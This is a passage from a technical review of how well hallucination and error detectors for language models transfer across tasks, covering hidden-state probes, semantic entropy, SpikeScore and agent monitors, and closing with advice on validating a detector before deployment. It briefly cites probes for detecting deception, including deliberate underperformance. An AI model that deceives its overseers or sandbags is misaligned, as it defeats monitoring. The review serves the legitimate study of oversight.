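Pan and colleagues tested transfer across five categories of website, such as travel and health services. They trained a monitor on four categories and tested it on the fifth. Its average AUROC was within 0.001 of that of an in-domain monitor trained on the same amount of data. The monitor uses signs such as repeated clicks, error messages and disagreement between ten sampled next actions, which don't depend much on what a website is about. However, the agent framework and benchmarks stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that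 the monitor would work on a coding agent.

Evidence from τ-bench is mixed on whether detectors that use hidden states transfer between domains. Naagarajan and Streif report that their detector scored nearly as well across the airline and shop domains as within them. But they also list as a limitation that the reference built from successful runs doesn't transfer cleanly between domains or work for a different agent. They advise collecting new successful runs for each deployment.

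A predictor can also become miscalibrated when it is applied to a new agent. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) took runs by ten coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, trained a predictor on nine agents and applied it to the tenth. The predictor stops a run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. Cao found no broad pattern of differences between agents, but two large errors remained in every check. Confidence in success was about 14 percentage points too high for GPT-5 mini, and confidence in failure was about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. Cao could not confirm either error on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, where the predictor never became confident enough to stop a GPT-5 mini run as a success.

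## Which internal features are shared between kinds of error

Detectors usually do worse when the task changes, but transfer scores alone can't show why. The three possible explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model has no shared signal of correctness. Whatever separates right from wrong trivia answers has no counterpart in mathematics or code. | Training on more tasks doesn't help with a task left out of training. |
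| The model has a shared signal, but the probe learns a shortcut, such as answer length. | Removing the shortcut from the training data improves transfer, even without labels from the new task. |
| The model has several signals, and each one covers only some tasks. | Transfer works between some pairs of tasks and fails between others. |

The transfer matrices show that transfer succeeds between some tasks and fails between others, which is consistent with there being several error signals. But shortcuts can produce the same pattern, and the multiple-choice format shared by Vaddi and Vaddi's law and science tasks may have done so.

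Different sets of factual questions share at least some signal. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trivia-trained probes beat chance on two other question sets in all three models, even though the training labels were balanced so that features of the answer alone, such as its length, couldn't predict them. The paper tested only short factual questions, so it provides little evidence about mathematics or code.

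### What a cosine near zero shows

Researchers often look for shared signals by comparing the directions that probes learn on different tasks. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ · ‖w_B‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and their probes transferred well between those two. They concluded that each task has its own "geometry of truth". However, cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lost when moved to another task.

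Two probes can rank answers similarly even when the cosine between their directions is low, partly because cosine gives every coordinate equal weight, regardless of how much it varies. Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 5 and 1. Probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate, so the rankings are similar.

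Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the cosine with Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √( (w_A · Σ w_A) · (w_B · Σ w_B) )

In the example, the weighted cosine is (25 − 1) / (25 + 1) = 0.92. For their probes in Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The hidden states in that model have 8,192 coordinates, but fewer than 100 directions account for most of their variation.

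The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If an in-domain probe is nearly perfect, as these were, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on the target task, so it can't be used to predict transfer before someone has labelled target data.

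Noise lowers cosines too. If two estimated directions have cosines of r_A and r_B with the directions that unlimited data would give, and their errors are independent, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × r_A × r_B

With r_A = r_B = 0.5, a true cosine of 0.6 would appear as 0.15. One check is to split one task's data in half and compare the directions found from each half. If their cosine is low, a low cosine between tasks is weak evidence that the tasks have different directions.

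Two directions with a small cosine may still be related. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, so a cosine of 0.15 would be very unlikely to arise by chance if all directions were equally likely. But hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so larger cosines can arise by chance. A high cosine can also mean that two probes learned the same shortcut.

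### A finding of orthogonality that didn't last

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of MMLU (exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). For each benchmark, they used about 50 questions to compute a direction from the hidden states of right and wrong answers. In two small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine similarity between any two benchmarks' directions was below 0.15 in absolute value. The paper's first version concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness in geometrically independent subspaces.

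The paper's own transfer results gave reason for doubt. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, choosing biology answers with the ARC direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by token probability, while the direction computed from biology questions gave no improvement. MMLU's validation sets have only 10 to 30 questions per subject, so the biology direction was probably very noisy, and a noisy direction will have a low cosine similarity with almost any other direction.

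Armstrong and colleagues have since expanded the paper from five models to 12 and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. Directions for the knowledge benchmarks are now similar to one another, and only TruthfulQA's is nearly orthogonal to them. This would be expected if the other directions partly track how plausible an answer sounds, because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often the plausible ones.

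The revision also reverses the main practical claim. The first version reported that the direction beat the model's own answer probabilities by up to 32 points on ARC and MMLU, but in the new version it does worse than the model's own output. A fairer baseline may explain much of the reversal. The original baseline was weak because it ranked answers by the average log-probability of their tokens, which gave Qwen 2.5 7B only 48% accuracy on ARC.

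### One general direction or a sum of specific ones

Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction can exist even if probes trained on one domain fail to find it. Their single-domain probes failed when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all their domains did about as well on each domain as a probe trained only on that domain.

A single direction can detect errors in several domains even if the domains don't share a signal. Suppose right and wrong answers differ only in coordinate 1 on trivia and only in coordinate 2 on code. The direction (1, 1, 0) would then work on both. It couldn't separate right from wrong answers on a third task where they differ only in coordinate 3.

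The probe that Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven tasks looks like such a sum, since it worked about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and no weighted combination of the six separate directions matched that probe either. They also trained sparse probes, which give most coordinates zero weight, and for most pairs of tasks fewer than 15% of the selected coordinates overlapped. The sparse result is weaker evidence, since training may select either of two coordinates that carry the same information.

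Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific directions in the same model. They first extracted directions that worked across all domains, then removed them from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes did well on their own domain but performed close to chance on others. When they instead erased information about a single kind of truth, the remaining probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others. They conclude that general, specific and partly shared directions coexist.

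Ying and colleagues also added these directions to a smaller model's activations while it judged factual answers. Most of the domain-specific directions made the correct answer slightly more likely relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it slightly less likely. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not used by the model. The evidence therefore best fits several partly overlapping signals, though most of it comes from statements that researchers supplied and not from models' own mistakes.

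A shared signal can also be present but hidden by differences between domains. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al.) computed simple statistics of hidden states and attention, such as how spread out the hidden states are. Within mathematics, history and counting questions, these statistics all correlated with factual errors, but their averages differed so much between domains that they detected errors poorly on the pooled data. Comparing each answer with altered copies of itself raised AUROC on the pooled data by more than 34 points. For "4 x 3 is 12", the copies might say 13, 9 and 15. The errors were planted in a fixed template, so real ones may be harder to detect.

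Work on deception provides an analogy. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested probes for Llama 3.1 8B on three deception datasets absent from training. Restricting the hidden states to a few principal components of the training data brought transfer close to in-domain performance. Choosing the components without target labels was less effective. When a language model picked those whose examples seemed to reflect deception in general, this closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading but 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. These findings may not apply to honest mistakes, because a deceptive model usually has the correct information.

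### Facts, sums and counting

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how far a truth signal extends by making tasks gradually harder. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and trained a probe at each of its 32 layers. Some statements require only recall, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others require calculation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", or counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

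Probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4, while probes for sums peaked much later. Between layers 4 and 10, however, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, they ranked them correctly. Testing at a single layer can therefore make a shared signal look absent or reversed.

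The prompt changed the directions too. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became nearly orthogonal to the original ones. Removing "Answer:" brought them back close to the originals. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright" still changed them, though less. The request to judge the statement therefore can't be the whole cause.

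In this model, sums and factual statements nonetheless share a signal that probes can use to detect errors. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to assess the statements. Probes trained on two-step calculations transferred poorly to factual statements without such a prompt but reached 0.96 with it.

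Counting was harder. If a statement lists two cities, the model can check each one separately, and in-domain probes were nearly perfect. Their AUROC fell to about 0.8 with three cities and dropped little further with longer lists. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 and one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the first recovered only 22% of the second's gain over chance. The model had learned the facts about these cities, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain the failure.

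Whether the trivia directions work on a task may therefore depend more on how many intermediate results the model has to track than on whether the task is mathematical. This fits the finding that they work on simple sums but fail on word problems. But longer lists also make longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length contributes. They found the same difficulty with counting in all four of their models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

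### Low confidence

If detectors for different tasks share a signal, the most obvious candidate is the model's confidence in its output. Token probabilities are available for every task, and few of Orgad and colleagues' transferred probes beat a score based on these probabilities.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to detectors that already use the model's outputs. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, in the same order. Hidden states contain some extra information, but on these tasks a detector gets most of the benefit from outputs alone.

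A model's confidence can help detect many kinds of error, but it is unreliable. It was nearly useless on Orgad and colleagues' pronoun questions, and it can't reveal errors the model makes confidently.

### Familiarity with the entity

A model can also have internal features that indicate whether it knows the person or place in a question. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) describes two that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, then looked for features that were active for only one group across four types of entity. These features affect whether the model answers. Activating the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all questions about unknown entities, and activating the "known" feature made it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

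Detectors can get high scores from familiarity alone. In the identifier task, using only the identifier named in each question gave an AUROC of 0.983 for the Qwen model.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested what happens when a model is wrong about something familiar. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him, instead of Honolulu. To find such errors in Llama 3 8B, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

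Detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. This gap is partly due to how associated errors are defined, as errors that rely on the subject in the way correct answers do. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in tests that were not used for labelling, such as corrupting the hidden states at the subject's name.

The mix of errors depends on how well known the subjects are:

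| Subjects, by Wikipedia page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of errors on the least-viewed subjects and 29% of errors on the most-viewed. A detector could therefore perform much better on obscure trivia than on questions about well-known people.

Familiarity would also explain some of the failure to transfer from trivia to mathematics. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. The two usually worked about equally well, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions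 that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

The mathematics probes therefore seem to detect how hard a problem is for models in general. Trivia probes also pick up something about what a particular model has memorized, but this helps little on word problems and may not help on some other kinds of questions. In *DECK* (2026), a trivia probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 on TriviaQA but close to chance on SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions.

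### Disagreement among possible answers

Detectors that compare repeated answers miss an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Then they tested detectors on each kind of error, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. These are average AUROCs over both datasets and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters:

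| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy is the best untrained method for detecting inconsistent errors, but it does worse than chance on self-consistent ones. The samples for a self-consistent error all agree by definition, whereas the samples for a correct answer sometimes vary.

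The Obama example shows how all three signals can miss the same error. The model has learned a lot about Obama, so a detector based on familiarity doesn't flag the answer. If the association with Chicago is strong enough, the model gives "Chicago" a high probability and repeats it in every sample. Using a larger model won't necessarily fix this. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

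The probes do better than the other methods on self-consistent errors, so hidden states must contain some information beyond confidence and disagreement. However, the researchers trained these probes specifically on self-consistent errors, and a probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse.

### A general sense of error

The remaining candidate for a shared feature is a signal that an answer is wrong, whatever the reason. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a signal exists. A model must encode its own decision to refuse, but it needn't represent whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. In the paper's experiments, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

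*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for such a signal. The paper compares it to the way someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. A model could similarly recognise a wrong answer once the answer is complete, because it can then process the question and answer together.

To test this, they had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and later judge its own answers. They trained probes on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer, before the request to judge it. Among wrong answers, token probabilities couldn't predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), but the probe could (0.958). When they corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the hidden state at the line break let the model detect errors again.

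However, the probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its incorrect ones. As a yes-or-no error detector, its verdict has an AUROC of (1 + 0.32 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.65, compared with 0.76 for its token probabilities. A graded verdict would probably score higher.

It is also unclear whether the signal is general. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on MNLI scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, but one trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.587 on MNLI. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.132, but this measure is symmetric, so it can't explain why transfer worked only from MNLI to TriviaQA. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test long reasoning, code or tool calls.

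An internal check like this can catch a confident mistake only if the model has other information that conflicts with its answer. If the model has learned only the false association, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Tan and colleagues fed the answers to a second model and combined a probe on that model's hidden states with the original probe. For probes trained on the other dataset, this raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. Different models often make different self-consistent errors: Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen 2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made them.

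## Training choices that improve transfer

Most of the detectors that transferred poorly read hidden states directly and were trained on a single dataset, with each answer labelled right or wrong. Researchers have since tried changing the training data, the labels and the signal a detector reads. Each change has helped in some tests, but almost all of those tests used short questions with known answers. In the few direct comparisons, a few hundred labelled examples from the target domain usually helped at least as much as these changes.

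### More varied training data

One reason to train on many datasets at once is that their shortcuts differ. If short answers are mostly right in one dataset and mostly wrong in another, a probe trained on both can't rely on length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*.

A logistic regression probe for Llama 2 7B, trained on just the TruthfulQA dataset, correctly classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Another probe was then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the same eight. Those eight datasets cover three tasks absent from training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

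| Method | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Probe trained on 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% |
| The same, plus examples from the test dataset itself | 79.1% |

The varied data raised accuracy by 15 points. Variety mattered much more than quantity, since ten examples from each dataset (about 410 in all) worked about as well as 800 from each. Training on examples from the test dataset added another 8 points, and more than half of this gain came from the two sets of summaries. These examples raised accuracy from 66% to 90% on XSum, a set of news summaries, but only from 71% to 75% on TriviaQA.

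However, these probes judged answers that the researchers supplied. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong ones, so the XSum probe may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4's style. None of the three test tasks was mathematics or code. In Llama 2 13B, the best probe was only 1.2 points more accurate than asking the model.

Other evidence on training with varied data is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues' detector trained on four tasks did better on unseen word problems than their detector trained on trivia. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* reports that a 2026 study by Cho and colleagues also found that joint training improves transfer between datasets. But Azizian and colleagues' probes still did poorly on a task left out of training, as one would expect if the probes only added up a separate signal for each training task.

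### Labels that make length and style uninformative

*Generalizable Probes* tries to remove shortcuts within a single dataset. Suppose a model answers the El Alamein question with "Egypt" on one attempt and "Libya" on another. The researchers add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train a probe to predict whether the added word fits:

| Answer | Added word | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|
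| Egypt (right) | True | Yes |
| Egypt (right) | False | No |
| Libya (wrong) | True | No |
| Libya (wrong) | False | Yes |

The training data contain equal numbers of all four classes, so neither the added word nor the length or style of an answer can predict the label by itself. To beat chance, the probe has to combine the added word with some information about the answer. To score a new answer, one can add "True" and use the probe's predicted probability that the word fits.

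The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions, which gave between 640,000 and 1.2 million training examples per model. Their probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers. They compared it with the same kind of network trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels at the end of the answer. These are the AUROCs, with the four-class probe first and the ordinary one second:

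| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.759 / 0.769 | 0.745 / 0.654 | 0.653 / 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 / 0.752 | 0.710 / 0.694 | 0.678 / 0.642 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.732 / 0.615 | 0.678 / 0.607 | 0.573 / 0.585 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six transfers and led by an average of 0.05 across all six. With Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better than the four-class probes on TriviaQA but worse elsewhere, which is the best evidence that the ordinary probes relied on shortcuts. Qwen's four-class probe already led by 0.12 on TriviaQA, so its lead on HaluEval may have little to do with transfer.

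The labels may not be the whole cause, since the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. A neural network could still use answer length as a shortcut by combining it with the added word. Suppose 80% of short answers are right and 80% of long ones are wrong. The network would then be correct 80% of the time if it judged that "True" fits only short answers and "False" fits only long ones. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may use a shortcut like this. Training on right and wrong answers of matched length would show how much the shortcut matters.

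The labels also need to be accurate. On the science questions in SciQ, Srey and colleagues found that labels based on word overlap with the reference answer agreed with a human's 55% of the time, compared with 94% for labels from a language model judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels scored highest, but the judge also labelled the test answers, which favours those probes.

### How many dimensions transfer needs

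For Gemma, the researchers also tested how far they could compress the hidden states before transfer worsened. They kept only the directions that captured most of the training data, then retrained the four-class probe.

| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
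| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | not significant |

With 64 directions, the probe kept 85% of its margin above chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. Someone who chose the number of directions by TriviaQA score would miss most of the loss on PopQA. All three datasets are factual, so the number of directions needed for mathematics or code is still unknown.

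### Features that carry less information about the task

Compression can also mean replacing the hidden states with a few statistics about them. Srey and colleagues used linear probes to compare 19 kinds of feature on seven benchmarks, which they grouped by format into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice.

The feature that transferred best between formats, "internal variance", consists of just three numbers. One is the circular variance, which measures how much the direction of the hidden state changes across layers:

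V = 1 − ‖ average over layers of h / ‖h‖ ‖

Here h is a layer's hidden state, averaged over the answer's tokens. V is 0 if h points the same way at every layer, and 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 if there are two layers whose hidden states are at right angles. The second number summarises how the layers' hidden states vary together, and the third is the entropy of the token probabilities. Three numbers can hold little information about a question's subject or format.

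In the table below, the in-domain scores are averages over five models, while the transfer scores are for Qwen3 8B alone. The lookback ratio compares the model's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer so far.

| Feature | In-domain | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
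| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

Raw hidden states did better than internal variance until the format changed. The best feature therefore depends on the kind of shift an operator expects, and choosing by in-domain scores alone would favour the features that lose the most under shift. The best feature also depends on the model, since the individual features ranked quite differently in Gemma 3 12B, although raw features again lost much of their lead when the format changed.

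Using few features doesn't guarantee good transfer. The ten highest token probabilities did worse than averaged hidden states on both kinds of shift, and entropy did worse than chance, with an average below 0.5. A linear probe on entropy alone can learn only whether high or low values indicate an error and how to scale them, so this result means that the rule it learned on one dataset was often wrong for another.

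Entropy can be used without training by treating higher values as a sign of error. On claims from long texts, it averaged between 0.61 and 0.68 in three models. Probes trained on all seven benchmarks did about as well on these claims when they used internal variance (0.59 to 0.68) or the ten highest probabilities at every layer (0.61 to 0.69). Probes trained the same way on the last hidden state scored only 0.55 to 0.59, so varied data wasn't enough to make raw hidden states transfer to long text.

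TriLens, which also uses output probabilities at every layer, transferred well between benchmarks. However, Srey and colleagues' results show that transfer depends on how a detector uses those probabilities and which tasks it is trained and tested on.

The two studies had conflicting results on whether larger probes transfer better. Srey and colleagues found that neural networks generally transferred worse than linear probes, while in *Generalizable Probes* they transferred better in five of six cases. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Srey and colleagues had about 800 examples per dataset, so a larger probe could more easily memorise that dataset's peculiarities.

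### Continuing the conversation

A detector can also use the conversation that follows an answer. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) had the model continue the conversation and measured how sharply its error score jumped, a measure they call SpikeScore.

In one example from Deng and colleagues, Brenda's mother shares 14 cookies equally between two guests, and the model answers that each gets 5. After a prompt to analyse the problem step by step, it corrects this to 7. At the next prompt it goes back to 5, on the grounds that some cookies might be saved. Models sometimes revise correct answers too, but the researchers expected sharper reversals when the first answer was wrong.

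The follow-up prompts start mild, with lines such as "Great! Continue.", and become more demanding. At each turn, a SAPLMA probe trained on one dataset gives the latest reply an error score S. SpikeScore is the largest change in slope anywhere in the sequence:

SpikeScore = max over k of | S(k+1) − 2·S(k) + S(k−1) |

If three successive scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, the value at the middle score is |0.4 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.1. A steady rise from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0, so gradual drift doesn't count.

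The researchers used six datasets: TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), Belebele and CoQA (reading comprehension), MATH, and SVAMP (simple word problems). They trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other five. The table shows the average AUROC over all six choices of training set. ICR Probe, another detector designed to transfer, tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer.

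| Model | SAPLMA alone | Perplexity | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.569 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.576 | 0.643 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.571 | 0.611 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.579 | 0.630 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

With TriviaQA as the only training set, SpikeScore averaged an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77 on the other five datasets, the best result for a trivia-trained detector on a mixture that includes mathematics. Much of the gain comes from measuring spikes across the conversation. When the researchers replaced the SAPLMA probe with perplexity, this still raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08 over perplexity on the first answer.

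The main drawback of SpikeScore is the extra computation. By default, a conversation has 20 turns, so the model has to generate 19 more replies for every answer it checks, and the conversation it has to process gets longer each time. AUROC levels off only after about 15 to 20 turns, and beyond that correct answers start to produce spikes too. Deng and colleagues give no timings, but for a two-word trivia answer, the follow-up replies could easily take more than 20 times as many tokens as the answer. ICR Probe needs only the original answer, and SpikeScore beat it by less than 0.01 on two of the four models.

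SpikeScore's AUROC changed little when the researchers varied the prompts. Choosing different follow-up prompts from the same library changed it by at most about 0.02. Telling the models never to contradict the user lowered it by no more than 0.02, because the models usually stopped following this instruction after four or five turns.

Deng and colleagues also prove that a random wrong answer will have a higher SpikeScore than a random right one at least 77.5% of the time if wrong answers have more than twice the average SpikeScore of right ones and the scores vary within certain limits. However, they checked these conditions only on their six datasets, so the proof doesn't guarantee the result in a new domain such as code. A model that is confidently wrong, as in the Obama birthplace example, might also never waver. The experiments didn't separate such errors from others.

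### Predicting semantic entropy

Computing semantic entropy requires several answers to each question. A *semantic entropy probe*, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only one answer once it is trained. During training, the model answers each question several times, and the probe learns to predict the resulting entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

Because the training target doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, an operator could train the probe on unlabelled questions from the target domain. This only works if the sampled answers are easy to compare by meaning, and programs and plans often aren't.

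In Deng and colleagues' transfer tests, semantic entropy probes averaged 0.52 to 0.53, close to chance, while semantic entropy computed from actual samples averaged 0.62 to 0.67. The probes therefore seem to have lost most of the signal when the dataset changed. However, this is weak evidence against the original probes, because those predict whether entropy is high or low, while Deng and colleagues' version predicts its value.

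Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would share semantic entropy's blind spot for errors that the model repeats in every sample.

### Labelling a few hundred target examples

The most direct alternative is to train on labelled answers from the target domain. Srey and colleagues tested this by comparing probes trained on 256 labelled biography claims with probes trained on about 7,000 answers from their seven benchmarks, using claims from biographies as the test. The "best" columns show the highest score among several features and combinations, chosen using the test results, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

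| Model | Last hidden state, benchmarks | Last hidden state, 256 claims | Best probe, benchmarks | Best probe, 256 claims | Untrained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.549 | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.782 | 0.669 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.558 | 0.741 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.661 | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.756 |

For a probe on raw hidden states, 256 local labels were far more useful than thousands of labels from elsewhere. Choosing better features closed much of that gap in Qwen and Gemma and all of it in Llama. A smaller set of local labels may not be enough. In Qwen, the hidden-state probe scored 0.648 with 64 labels and 0.724 with 128.

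The local probes may have benefited from recognising people they had seen in training. The biography claims came from texts about 100 people, with around eight or nine claims each. Unless the researchers kept each person's claims together when splitting the data, the same person could have appeared in both the training and test sets.

The benefit also didn't extend far. The Qwen hidden-state probe fell from 0.782 to 0.647 on biographies of other people, which were written in response to "Tell me a bio of" instead of "Tell me a paragraph bio of". Part of this drop may come from the labels, because the judge had reference texts only for the first set of biographies. The probe averaged 0.620 across that second set and seven other subjects, such as films and cities, while the internal variance probe trained on the benchmarks scored 0.681 on the same claims. Local labels are therefore better for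 a narrow, stable domain, but robust features are safer if the subjects will keep changing.

The number of labels needed also depends on the share of claims that are true. About a third of Qwen's biography claims were true, so 256 labels would include roughly 85 true claims and 171 false ones. But 89% of its claims about books were true, so 256 labels would include only about 28 false claims, and it would take about 760 labels to include 85 false ones.

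No study has compared all the remedies with retraining on the same data. SpikeScore comes close to in-domain training in a comparison that is rough because the datasets and labels differ. It averaged 0.75 to 0.79 after transfer, while SAPLMA trained in-domain averaged 0.78 on both question answering and mathematics for the same four models in the OpenHalDet benchmark. An in-domain probe also avoids the 19 extra replies that SpikeScore needs. *Generalizable Probes* did not train probes on HaluEval or PopQA, so we can't tell how much of the in-domain signal its four-class labels recover.

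Training a probe on many benchmarks and then adapting it with a small number of labels from the target domain may work better than either approach alone. Srey and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. An operator needs some labelled answers from the target domain anyway to test a transferred detector, so labelling a few hundred more for training may add relatively little effort.

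## How to validate a detector before deployment

Suppose a shop wants to use a trivia-trained probe to monitor an agent that issues refunds. Published transfer results vary too much between tasks and models to show whether this will work, so the shop has to test the probe on the agent's own outputs. The steps below are in order, because a mistake in an early step, such as labelling, makes the later ones unreliable.

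### Define the error and label it

Refunding $500 instead of $50 loses a shop $450, while an unneeded order lookup only wastes a second. If the shop counts both as errors and most of them are lookups, a probe could get a high AUROC by detecting the lookups and still miss the wrong refunds. The shop should leave errors that a schema check catches out of the evaluation, since it doesn't need a probe for those.

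Where possible, labels should come from running the output. The shop can replay each request on a copy of its database and check whether the right customer got the right amount. Programs can be checked with tests.

Word overlap with a reference answer is a poor test of whether an output is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) labelled short answers both by word overlap and by asking GPT-4o-mini for a verdict. For Mistral 7B's answers to search queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 against the word-overlap labels and 0.584 against GPT-4o-mini's labels. People also checked 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. They agreed with 40% of the "wrong" labels from word overlap and 74% of the "wrong" labels from GPT-4o-mini. A judge model is therefore better, but someone still needs to check a sample of its labels by hand.

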